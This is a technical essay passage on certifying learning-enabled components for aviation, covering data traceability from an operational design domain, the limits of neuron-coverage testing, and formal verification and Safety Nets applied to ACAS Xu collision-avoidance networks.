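The proposed replacement traces requirements to the data, starting from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the developers intend the model to work. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines the ODD as a description of the model's possible inputs, which developers can break down into parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. Developers trace each parameter to the corresponding operating condition of the whole system, if there is one. They then use the parameters' ranges to write requirements for the data and to check that the data are complete.

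Pai's "No Entry" sign warning can serve as an example. The ODD and data requirements below are invented, and a real project would need far more detail.

1. System requirement: the aircraft shall warn the crew when it taxis towards a "No Entry" sign.
2. Model requirement: the network shall miss the sign in at most one image in ten, in every combination of conditions in the ODD.
3. ODD: day, dusk or night; clear air, rain, fog or snow; four bands of distance between 20 and 100 metres; three bands of viewing angle; and a clean or dirty lens.
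4. Data requirements: these ranges give 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. The test data shall include at least 29 different signs in each, and the training data shall cover all 288 as well.
5. Datasets: each image comes with a label that marks the sign, plus the conditions, the airport, the date and the name of the person who labelled it. The developers keep training and test images apart, and freeze each collection under a version number.
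6. Training record: the versions of the dataset and the training program, all the settings, the starting point of the random number generator, and a digital fingerprint of the finished file of weights.
7. Test results for each of the 288 combinations, filed under the same fingerprint.

A reviewer can check every link up to the datasets item by item, for example by confirming that the data contain 29 signs at dusk, in snow, at long range, from the side, and through a dirty lens. The training record is also exact. But the link between the data and what the network does with them is statistical. Here the reviewer has a test result instead of the line of code that could be read at this point in the gear warning's chain.

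The number 29 comes from the calculation behind the rule of three. A network that misses one image in ten has a 0.9²⁹ chance, or just under 5 per cent, of detecting all 29 signs, so 29 detections are decent evidence that the miss rate is below one in ten. But a network that misses one in ten in every combination would still pass about 14 of the 288 combinations by luck. A network that misses one in twenty, half the allowed rate, would pass any given combination only 23 per cent of the time. To avoid rejecting good networks, the developers would have to allow some misses and collect many more than the minimum 8,352 images.

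Someone other than the developers should also check the data. The process that Cima and colleagues describe ends with an independent check that the developers used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements. Redman and colleagues propose putting requirements, datasets and models under configuration control, so that every change is recorded.

Werner and colleagues note that regulators have issued no guidance on tools or methods for these steps, and propose tables for defining the operational design domain (ODD). They tried the tables on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and got a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts for the same task. The later version of the paper, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), still lists traceability between the operating conditions, the ODD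 and the networks among the key remaining challenges.

### Where a model came from and why it fails

A record of this kind is often called data lineage. If engineers discover that a contractor mislabelled the dusk images from one airport, they can use the record to look up which models trained on those images, then correct the labels and train again. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the record helps to find the causes of anomalies and confirms that the model on the aircraft came from a known training run. The table of 288 combinations also partly serves the purpose of ordinary forward tracing, because an empty row shows a condition that nobody covered.

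Suppose the network misses a sign even though every label is correct and every row is full. The engineers can list all the training images, but they can't tell from the list which ones, if any, led to the miss, because every image helped set the same weights.

The engineers can add more dusk images and train again, which may well fix the fault. But retraining can change any of the weights, and a network that has improved at dusk may have got worse in rain, so they would have to repeat the tests for all 288 combinations. By contrast, when a programmer corrects one line of the gear warning, the trace links show which requirements and tests the change affects. Redman and colleagues therefore advise developers to find out how training on new data affects earlier performance, and recommend certifying any retrained model again before it goes into service.

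The record also does not show what a network relies on. Redman and colleagues retell a story, probably untrue, about a military network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but was actually distinguishing the weather, because the photographs of enemy tanks were taken on overcast days. Their own footnote leads to an essay that calls the story an urban legend, but the mistake is realistic. If most of the signs in a training set stand next to mown grass, the network may come to depend on the grass, even though all the labels are right and the paperwork is complete. The tests would expose the problem only if they included enough signs without grass, and the ODD above has no parameter for grass.

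### Data as requirements

Defenders of the data-based approach can reply that the chain is complete because the data are the detailed requirements. Each labelled image specifies an input and the correct output. Reviewers can check each label, and changing the data changes what the network does, as changing the requirements should.

Redman and colleagues agree that datasets take the place of detailed requirements in machine learning, but they concluded in 2020 that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification. A set of examples doesn't specify the right output for any other input. The gear warning has eight possible inputs, and a complete specification gives the right output for all of them. If a developer labels only five, 2³ = 8 different functions agree with every label but differ on the other three inputs, and only one of them is the function the developer wanted.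 A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10 to the power of 24,082 possible values. Any dataset labels only a tiny fraction of these, and the design of the network and the training algorithm determine the outputs for the rest.

If the data are the requirements, there is also no basis for calling a dataset wrong. A dataset without night images would specify a network for daytime use, and an engineer could call it incomplete only by citing a requirement that doesn't come from the dataset. The reply therefore works only in a weaker form, in which the data are the lowest tier of requirements and must satisfy a written tier above them, such as the ODD and the limit on misses. Gabreau and colleagues seem to have this weaker form in mind when they ask how datasets may "contribute to the specification".

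The AVSI (2020) project set out to address four questions, including how to tell whether the data are complete. It produced a short set of criteria for datasets. Several of them, such as checks for missing values or wrong formats, are easy to automate. But the most important criterion, that data "should be representative of the problem under analysis", states the goal but gives no way to tell whether a dataset meets it. Three years later, Cofer still listed determining completeness as a challenge. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects data to cover the whole domain of valid input values.

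Cofer suggests testing models that have a few numerical inputs at high resolution across their whole operational design domain (ODD). With five inputs and 50 values for each, a computer that tests a million combinations a second would get through all of them, about 312 million, in just over five minutes. Small gaps between the test points would remain.

For images, Cofer asks whether developers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space". They would describe scenes in a scripting language, generate labelled images from the descriptions, and measure completeness by the scenarios covered. The 288 combinations above are a crude version of this. This approach measures completeness only against the parameters that somebody thought to list. If the developers add the condition of the sign (new, faded or partly covered), the list grows to 864 combinations and the minimum test set to 25,056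 images. The list still omits red lights reflected in wet tarmac, and developers can't discover that omission by counting images. Generated images also have to resemble real ones, and Redman and colleagues want developers to qualify any simulator they use to produce them.

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) takes the opposite approach and extracts an abstract model of the required system from the training data. The idea is that realistic images make up a tiny and fairly orderly part of all possible images. A machine learning technique can produce a compact map of that part, called a manifold. Testers can use the map to look for cases that the tests have skipped, so they don't have to think of every parameter in advance. However, the map may not include conditions missing from the data, so it is better at finding gaps in the tests than gaps in the data.

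### Interpretability as a trace

All of this assumes that nobody can interpret the weights. If engineers could work out what each part of a network does, they could link requirements to those parts and have something close to ordinary traceability. They can do this for very small networks; for example, they can see from the weights of the single unit that implemented the gear warning that the warning requires all three conditions. Interpretability research tries to do the same for networks with millions or billions of weights.

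In 2020, tracing requirements into a trained network was still a long way from working. Redman and colleagues described image networks whose early layers detect edges and whose later layers detect shapes such as eyes and noses, but they judged most of the methods for studying such networks to be heuristic. A developer could use these methods to test a guess about how a network works, but not to extract firm rules from it.

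A usable trace would have to identify which parts of the network carry out each requirement and which requirement each part serves. It would also have to explain nearly all of the network, because any part left unexplained could produce behaviour that nobody asked for.

Research on language models has since come closer to the first of these. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of a model with a substitute built from units that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced which features led to the output for a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features representing Texas helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped these for features representing California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a picture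 of which inputs a network responds to, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change.

But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful analyses captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each analysis also covers a single prompt, whereas a trace has to hold for every input in the ODD. The one-quarter figure comes from a large language model and may not apply to a sign detector, which is much smaller and does only one thing. Still, an auditor would not approve a conventional program if most of it could not be traced to a requirement.

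In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues still regard the weights of deep networks as impossible for people to interpret, which they say limits how directly requirements can be linked to implementation. They write that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic.

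## Experiments on structural coverage of neural networks

A tool that shows which parts of a neural network the tests have never used would be especially valuable if nobody can trace the network's parts to requirements. A similar tool for code exposed the forgotten `bench_mode` line in the gear warning. Since 2017 researchers have tried to build an equivalent for neural networks.

Ordinary coverage tools don't help, because a network's inference program is a few short loops and almost any input runs all of them. Pei, Cao and colleagues measured this in *DeepXplore* (2017) on 15 networks that read handwritten digits, classify photographs, steer cars or detect malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough. MC/DC is also easy to reach, because the main decision that depends on the data, whether a unit's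 sum is above zero, has only one condition, and a single image will usually switch some units on and leave others off. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for such code, but that the result isn't representative, because the behaviour is in the weights.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units, or neurons, whose output rises above a threshold in at least one test. With the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered only 0.3 to 33 per cent of the neurons. One test can run all the code, but in one of the digit networks a typical image activated only about 84 of the 268 neurons. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree,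 so that one test can give 100 per cent coverage.

The result depends heavily on the threshold, however. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), one input covers four of six neurons with a threshold of 0, but only one with a threshold of 0.75. Developers cannot determine which threshold to use from the aircraft's requirements.

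Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer criteria in *DeepGauge*. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. Depending on the criterion, the tests must reach each of k equal sections of that range (they used k = 1,000 and 10,000) or push the neuron's output outside it.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a condition neuron and a decision neuron if each switches on or off from one test to the other and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. They call this sign-sign coverage. Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value.

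*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) states that structural criteria are more likely than other kinds to enter certification procedures, partly because they resemble the measures engineers already use for software. The resemblance can be misleading, as a two-neuron network shows.

### A fault that full coverage misses

Suppose that a network is meant to compute y = 2x for x between −2 and 2, but its training data only ran from −1 to 1. Training produced this:

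y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

Between −1 and 1, both neurons are on, and the network correctly outputs (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x. Above 1, the second neuron is off and y = x + 1, so at x = 2 the network gives 3 instead of 4. The single test x = 0 switches on both neurons and passes.

The table shows the main criteria, each with a set of tests that covers as much of this network as possible. A neuron counts as on if its output is above zero, and each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 in training.

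| Criterion | Formula | Tests (values of x) | Fault found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above the threshold in some test ÷ all neurons | 0 | No |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | sections reached, summed over neurons ÷ (k × all neurons) | −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | No |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | neurons ever among the k most active in their layer ÷ all neurons | −0.5, 0.5 | No |
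| Boundary coverage | (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) ÷ (2 × all neurons) | −2, 2 | Yes |
| Strong activation coverage | neurons pushed above their range ÷ all neurons | −2, 2 | Yes |
| Sign-sign coverage | pairs covered ÷ all pairs in adjacent layers | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | No |
| Pattern coverage | on/off patterns reached ÷ all possible on/off patterns | −1, 0, 1 | No |

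The two criteria that find the fault require inputs unlike those in training, but they can't show whether such inputs matter. If x stays between −1 and 1 in operation, the failure at x = 2 is a false alarm. Full boundary coverage is also impossible here, because the output of a ReLU can't be negative.

Pattern coverage, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, is the strictest of the seven criteria. It requires a test for every combination of on and off neurons. The example has only three such patterns, since the two neurons are never off together, and three tests can cover them all without revealing the fault. Larger networks can have too many patterns to test. A network with 300 ReLU units, about the size of several that Sun and colleagues tested, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed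 about 4 × 10²⁶. At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues note that a few training inputs can achieve 100 per cent neuron coverage.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

An invented example shows only that a criterion can fail. To test whether higher coverage usually goes with finding more faults, researchers need to count faults, and most have counted adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. The standard methods for making them, called attacks, calculate how each pixel affects the network's output and adjust the pixels to cause an error.

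DeepXplore uses a similar search. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an image for which they give the same output, then alters the image until one network's output differs from the rest. It also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues found thousands of these differences. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

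Pei and colleagues also ran the search with and without the coverage goal, three times each, starting from 2,000 images of digits. They found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the goal and 776, 680 and 658 with it, about 12 per cent fewer. The goal raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because many can have the same cause, and that the coverage goal made the altered images differ more from the originals. But larger alterations don't show that the disagreements have more varied causes.

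Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial images to a test set raises coverage. When they added 10,000 to the 10,000 ordinary test images for a small network that recognises digits, boundary coverage rose from 9.1 to 16.2 per cent. For ResNet-50, a much larger network that classifies photographs, images from another attack raised it from 4.1 to 11.5 per cent. They took this as a sign that higher coverage means a better chance of finding defects. However, adding tests can never lower coverage, and they did not test how much the same number of extra ordinary images would raise it.

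*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) avoids this problem by keeping the size of the test sets fixed. Its experiment on sign-sign coverage used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a network that classifies small photographs. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so the sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. The experiment covered only one network and one attack, but the result agrees with the paper's findings for five other criteria.

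The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues was much larger. They modified two standard attacks, aiming to activate more neurons as well as fool the network. They then generated 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images in total, for eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. The networks read digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They measured faults by how often the attack succeeded.

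Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, while 33 showed a negative one. The first figure counts only strong correlations, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but a useful criterion should do far better than 2 in 64. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, with negative correlations between coverage and naturalness in 44 of the 64 results.

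Another possible explanation for the poor attack success is that adding any second goal to an attack may make it worse at the first. The experiment therefore shows that neuron coverage is a bad target when generating tests, but it doesn't show that coverage is useless. Harel-Canada and colleagues also say this.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether coverage helps to repair networks. They generated tests for eight networks on three datasets, using four coverage-based tools and two standard attacks, then retrained the networks on those tests. Accuracy on adversarial examples, their measure of quality, did not rise steadily with coverage. Networks retrained on the coverage-guided tests resisted the same kinds of alteration better but remained vulnerable to a standard attack. The reverse was true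 of networks retrained on that attack. The coverage-guided tools also tended to make larger, visible changes to the images, which Yan and colleagues compare to giving a program inputs that its specification rules out.

Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and confirmed that the standard attacks outperform coverage-driven testing. An earlier study of 100 networks, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found that coverage had limited correlation with robustness.

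### Faults in ordinary inputs

Li and colleagues had offered an explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). The criteria divide the possible inputs into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while natural images are very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, and its success may be wrongly attributed to coverage. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Li and colleagues also tried natural inputs and found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified.

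Some researchers have responded with better criteria. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) estimate which neurons matter most and measure how much the activity of those neurons varies across the tests. They report that this helped in experiments on several networks and datasets, again with adversarial examples.

A later criterion, NLC, is based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. Its inventors compared ordinary test images with a tenth as many altered images, none of which caused errors. A measure of how well tests find faults should rate the ordinary images higher, and only NLC did. The inventors defend coverage, but they concluded that the older criteria respond to how unusual an image is, whether or not the network gets it wrong. This may be the most damaging result for the older criteria.

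*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of NLC, objects that its inventors, like most researchers in the field, still used adversarial examples to represent faults. This focus may miss failures on difficult but ordinary inputs. Pilots using an airport sign detector, for example, are much more likely to encounter signs seen through a wet lens at dusk than images that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel.

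*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also cites work beyond image networks, including models that process program code and networks that learn by trial and error. Plain neuron coverage would probably be even easier to achieve in a large language model, because the model runs its layers for every token (a word or part of a word), so one long prompt gives each neuron thousands of chances to switch on.

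### A check on the tests

These experiments mostly use coverage in a way that DO-178C doesn't allow. They generate tests to raise coverage, or measure whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults. DO-178C uses coverage only to check tests written from the requirements.

Coverage may be a poor target for ordinary software as well as for neural networks. Yan and colleagues consider it largely proven that software improves as tests cover more of its code, but Harel-Canada and colleagues, writing for the same conference, cite research suggesting that code coverage may not be correlated with finding defects. If that research is right, a weak correlation doesn't by itself rule out using neuron coverage the way aviation uses code coverage, where the aim is for gaps in coverage to lead engineers to unintended behaviour.

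In an experiment close to this question, Pei and colleagues mislabelled 30 per cent of the nines in a training set as ones and trained a network on it. They then used DeepXplore to find images that this network classified as ones and a second network, trained on the correct labels, classified as nines. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. But they found the problem by comparing the two networks, and a developer who doesn't suspect the data won't have the second one.

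### Why a neuron is not a branch

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies neuron coverage by analogy with statements in a program. The analogy fails because a branch in a program usually marks a deliberate distinction. The programmer of the gear warning wrote `alt_ft < 500` because aircraft below 500 feet need different treatment from those above. Inputs that follow the same path through the code get the same treatment, so a test of one input can represent many others.

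Training determined the points where the two-neuron network changes its pattern, x = −1 and x = 1, and the intended function, y = 2x, has no separate cases. The error also grows gradually, from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, so a test just above x = 1 would give an almost correct output. Yan and colleagues similarly argue that covering a new statement in a program suggests that the test has exercised a new function, but a network's behaviour is continuous and may depend on the outputs of all its neurons together.

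Pei and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. In the network where a typical image activated about 84 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. Neuron activity clearly reflects what is in the image, but only what the network has learned to detect. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may just mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. If a network never learned to recognise half-hidden signs, it has no neurons for them, so leaving those signs out of the tests doesn't lower coverage. Cofer likewise lists insufficient data and unintended behaviour among the things that structural coverage can't detect in a network.

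Engineers would also struggle to interpret a gap in coverage. They can read an unexecuted line of code, but for a neuron that never switches on they have only a list of weights. Deleting the neuron would not change any test result, and would remove whatever it might have done later. But neurons that take part in both wanted and unwanted behaviour will count as covered, so this approach would not remove them.

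### Covering the inputs instead

The main alternative to structural coverage is to measure how much of the input space the tests cover. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using measures that don't depend on a network's structure alongside those that do. One practical reason is that measuring structural coverage takes a lot of resources when developers keep retraining the network.

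For the "No Entry" sign detector, the developers could measure coverage of the 288 combinations of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). If that is too many, they can use a software testing method that covers every pair of conditions, such as dusk with snow, or snow with a dirty lens. This requires only 16 well-chosen combinations. With 29 signs for each, the minimum test set shrinks from 8,352 images to 464. The smaller set is enough only if no failure requires more than two conditions at once. A network that fails only at dusk, in snow and with a dirty lens could pass every test.

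Covering all 288 combinations would catch that failure, but people write the list of conditions in an ODD, so full coverage of it would not reveal the saboteur's yellow stickers unless somebody had listed stickers. By contrast, structural coverage of ordinary code takes its list of things to check from the code itself, so nobody had to think of `bench_mode` in advance.

Another proposal measures how far each test is from the training data, and so needs no list of conditions. Its inventors call this surprise adequacy. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the developers record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for every training image. For a new image x, they then estimate how densely the training images are packed around it:

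density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)), summed over the n training images xᵢ

Here a(x) is the list of neuron outputs for x, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two lists are similar. An image with a low density is surprising. The tests should cover a range of surprise levels but exclude images too strange to be relevant.

This could draw attention to conditions that nobody listed, such as red lights reflected in wet tarmac, if somebody has collected an image of them. It would probably miss the stickers, because the saboteur put hundreds of stickered signs into the training data and another one would not be surprising. Yan and colleagues also tested a tool based on surprise, and their negative result applies to it.

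Input coverage can fully serve the original purpose when a model has only a few numerical inputs. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs so that the model only receives values the developers have already used. In the two-neuron example, rounding x to the nearest tenth leaves 41 possible inputs between −2 and 2. Testing all of them reveals 20 wrong outputs, and no behaviour remains hidden.

The time needed to test every combination of input values rises quickly with the number of inputs. With 50 values for each input, a computer that can test five inputs in about five minutes would need about 3,100 years for ten. The developers also need to know the right output for every combination. They often do if the network replaces an existing algorithm to save memory or computing time, and Cofer thinks it may be possible to show that such networks have no unintended functions.

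Rounding can make a model less accurate. Cofer also proposes calculating a limit on how much the output can change between the inputs that developers have tested. The output of the two-neuron network never changes more than twice as fast as x. If the tested inputs are 0.1 apart, every input between them is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output differs from the output at that tested input by at most 0.1.

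## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

A proven limit on how fast a network's output can change is a small mathematical guarantee that holds for every input between the tested ones. Formal verification takes the idea further and aims to prove that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests, as long as the method never classifies a property as true when it might be false. Developers who rely on it must also show that their requirements are complete, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. A proof about a trained network would be closely analogous if it could meet the same two conditions.

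### Solving by cases

The two-neuron network whose fault escaped most of the coverage criteria, a flawed attempt at y = 2x, can show how a proof works:

y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose the requirement is that y stays within 0.5 of 2x for x between −2 and 2. Each ReLU unit is an either/or constraint: either it is on and passes on its sum, or it is off and outputs zero. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, only simple linear equations remain, and it can work through the combinations:

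| First unit | Second unit | Possible when | Output | Error (y − 2x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x is from −1 to 1 | 2x | 0 |
| On | Off | x is above 1 | x + 1 | 1 − x, which reaches −1 at x = 2 |
| Off | On | x is below −1 | x − 1 | −1 − x, which reaches 1 at x = −2 |
| Off | Off | Never | – | – |

The solver reports x = 2 as a counterexample. If the requirement covers only inputs from −1 to 1, the first row proves that the network meets it. The solver needed no test cases, but it needed the formula y = 2x to compare the network with.

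A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases, because each unit can be either active or inactive. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one, or ruling one out, can be as hard as solving any of a large family of logic puzzles.

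The reason is that ReLU units can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", since it equals 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The single unit that implemented the gear warning computes "and". An engineer can therefore build a network whose output reaches 1 only if a given logical formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution, and no known method can do that.

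This concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how large a network a tool can handle in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the yearly contest for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. That year's contest included 100 networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

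### Bounding the output

Faster methods avoid most of the cases by calculating limits on the output. For the same network and requirement, with x between −1 and 1, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too.
2. 1 − x also lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second unit's output.
3. 2x lies between −2 and 2.
4. The error is the first output minus the second minus 2x, so it lies between 0 − 2 − 2 = −4 and 2 − 0 + 2 = 4.

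These limits are correct but too wide to be useful. The real error is zero throughout, but the calculation allows x to be 1 in one term and −1 in another. Cutting the range of x into pieces narrows the limits. For a piece of width w, the same steps limit the error to between −2w and 2w, so eight pieces of width 0.25 are enough to prove the requirement.

It is usually better to keep each limit as a formula in x. Neither sum can be negative here, so both units are always on, and the error is (x + 1) − (1 − x) − 2x = 0. If a unit's sum s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the tool replaces the bend in the ReLU with a straight line that lies above it:

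max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

With x between −2 and 2, the first unit's sum runs from −1 to 3, and the line is 0.75(x + 2). At x = −1 the line gives 0.75, while the unit's true output is 0. Such gaps can grow from layer to layer, so failing to prove a property this way doesn't mean the network is faulty. The tool then splits the range, or splits one unit into its two cases, and tries again. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 combine this splitting with straight-line bounds calculated on graphics processors.

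### Collision avoidance, from days to seconds

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified flight hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

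Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks with their solver, Reluplex, which puts off the either/or choices. When a unit's values don't match the ReLU rule, Reluplex repairs them, and it splits the unit into cases only after five repairs. After splitting about a tenth of the units, it could often settle the rest without more splits.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
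|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
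| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable behaviour. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong. A proof attempt can therefore reveal an error in the requirement as well as in the network.

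In the 2026 competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 problems about the same networks and properties. Three tools solved all of them, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most of the counterexamples concerned the property that Reluplex had found to fail. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the first property in the table for all 45 networks, taking about two seconds per network. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network and failed on four. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

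But ten properties are far from a complete specification. A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead might still output a turn in the wrong direction.

### Larger networks

The competition covered much larger networks too. These are α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
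| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
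| Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The results for VGG-16, which has millions of ReLU units, show that a few thousand neurons is no longer a general limit for formal verification. Levy and Perl give that limit as one reason to use statistical certificates. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use more complicated arithmetic than ReLU networks, and the tool left more than a third of the questions about two tiny ones unsolved. The range of inputs also matters, and some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary. Levy and Perl also object that a formal proof requires access to the weights. That is a problem for an outsider checking a company's secret model, but an aircraft manufacturer could make access a condition of buying a model.

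The road-sign results are discouraging for anyone building the "No Entry" sign detector, because every answer the tool found was a counterexample. But those networks use weights rounded to +1 or −1, so ordinary networks might do better.

### Safety Nets

A network that replaces a table has an unusual advantage, because the table gives the right answer for every entry. Developers can compare the two everywhere instead of choosing ten properties. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this in August 2026. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe four steps:

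1. Train networks on the whole table, holding nothing back for testing. The aim is to memorise a known function, so the usual worry about performance on new inputs doesn't arise.
2. Run the networks on every entry, or grid point, in the table.
3. Store the correct answer for each grid point that the networks get wrong in a small lookup table.
4. In operation, search the lookup table first, and use the network only if the input isn't there.

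The combined system is right at every grid point, however bad the networks are. Poor networks only make the lookup table larger. The team tried this on two simplified systems, one that gives turning advice and one that gives climbing and descending advice (a MiB is about a million bytes):

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
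| Grid points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based system would need. The Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller. Both would fit on one current flight computer, which has 512 MB of memory. On a workstation, they produce an output in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the system needs only one output a second.

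The comparison overstates the memory savings, because the 4 GiB figure is for a larger table than the ones the team compressed. Ordinary arrays with one byte per grid point could hold all the advice in the simplified tables in about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets take. The team estimates that tighter storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, smaller than its one-byte array. The study is much stronger evidence that the method gives correct answers than that it saves memory.

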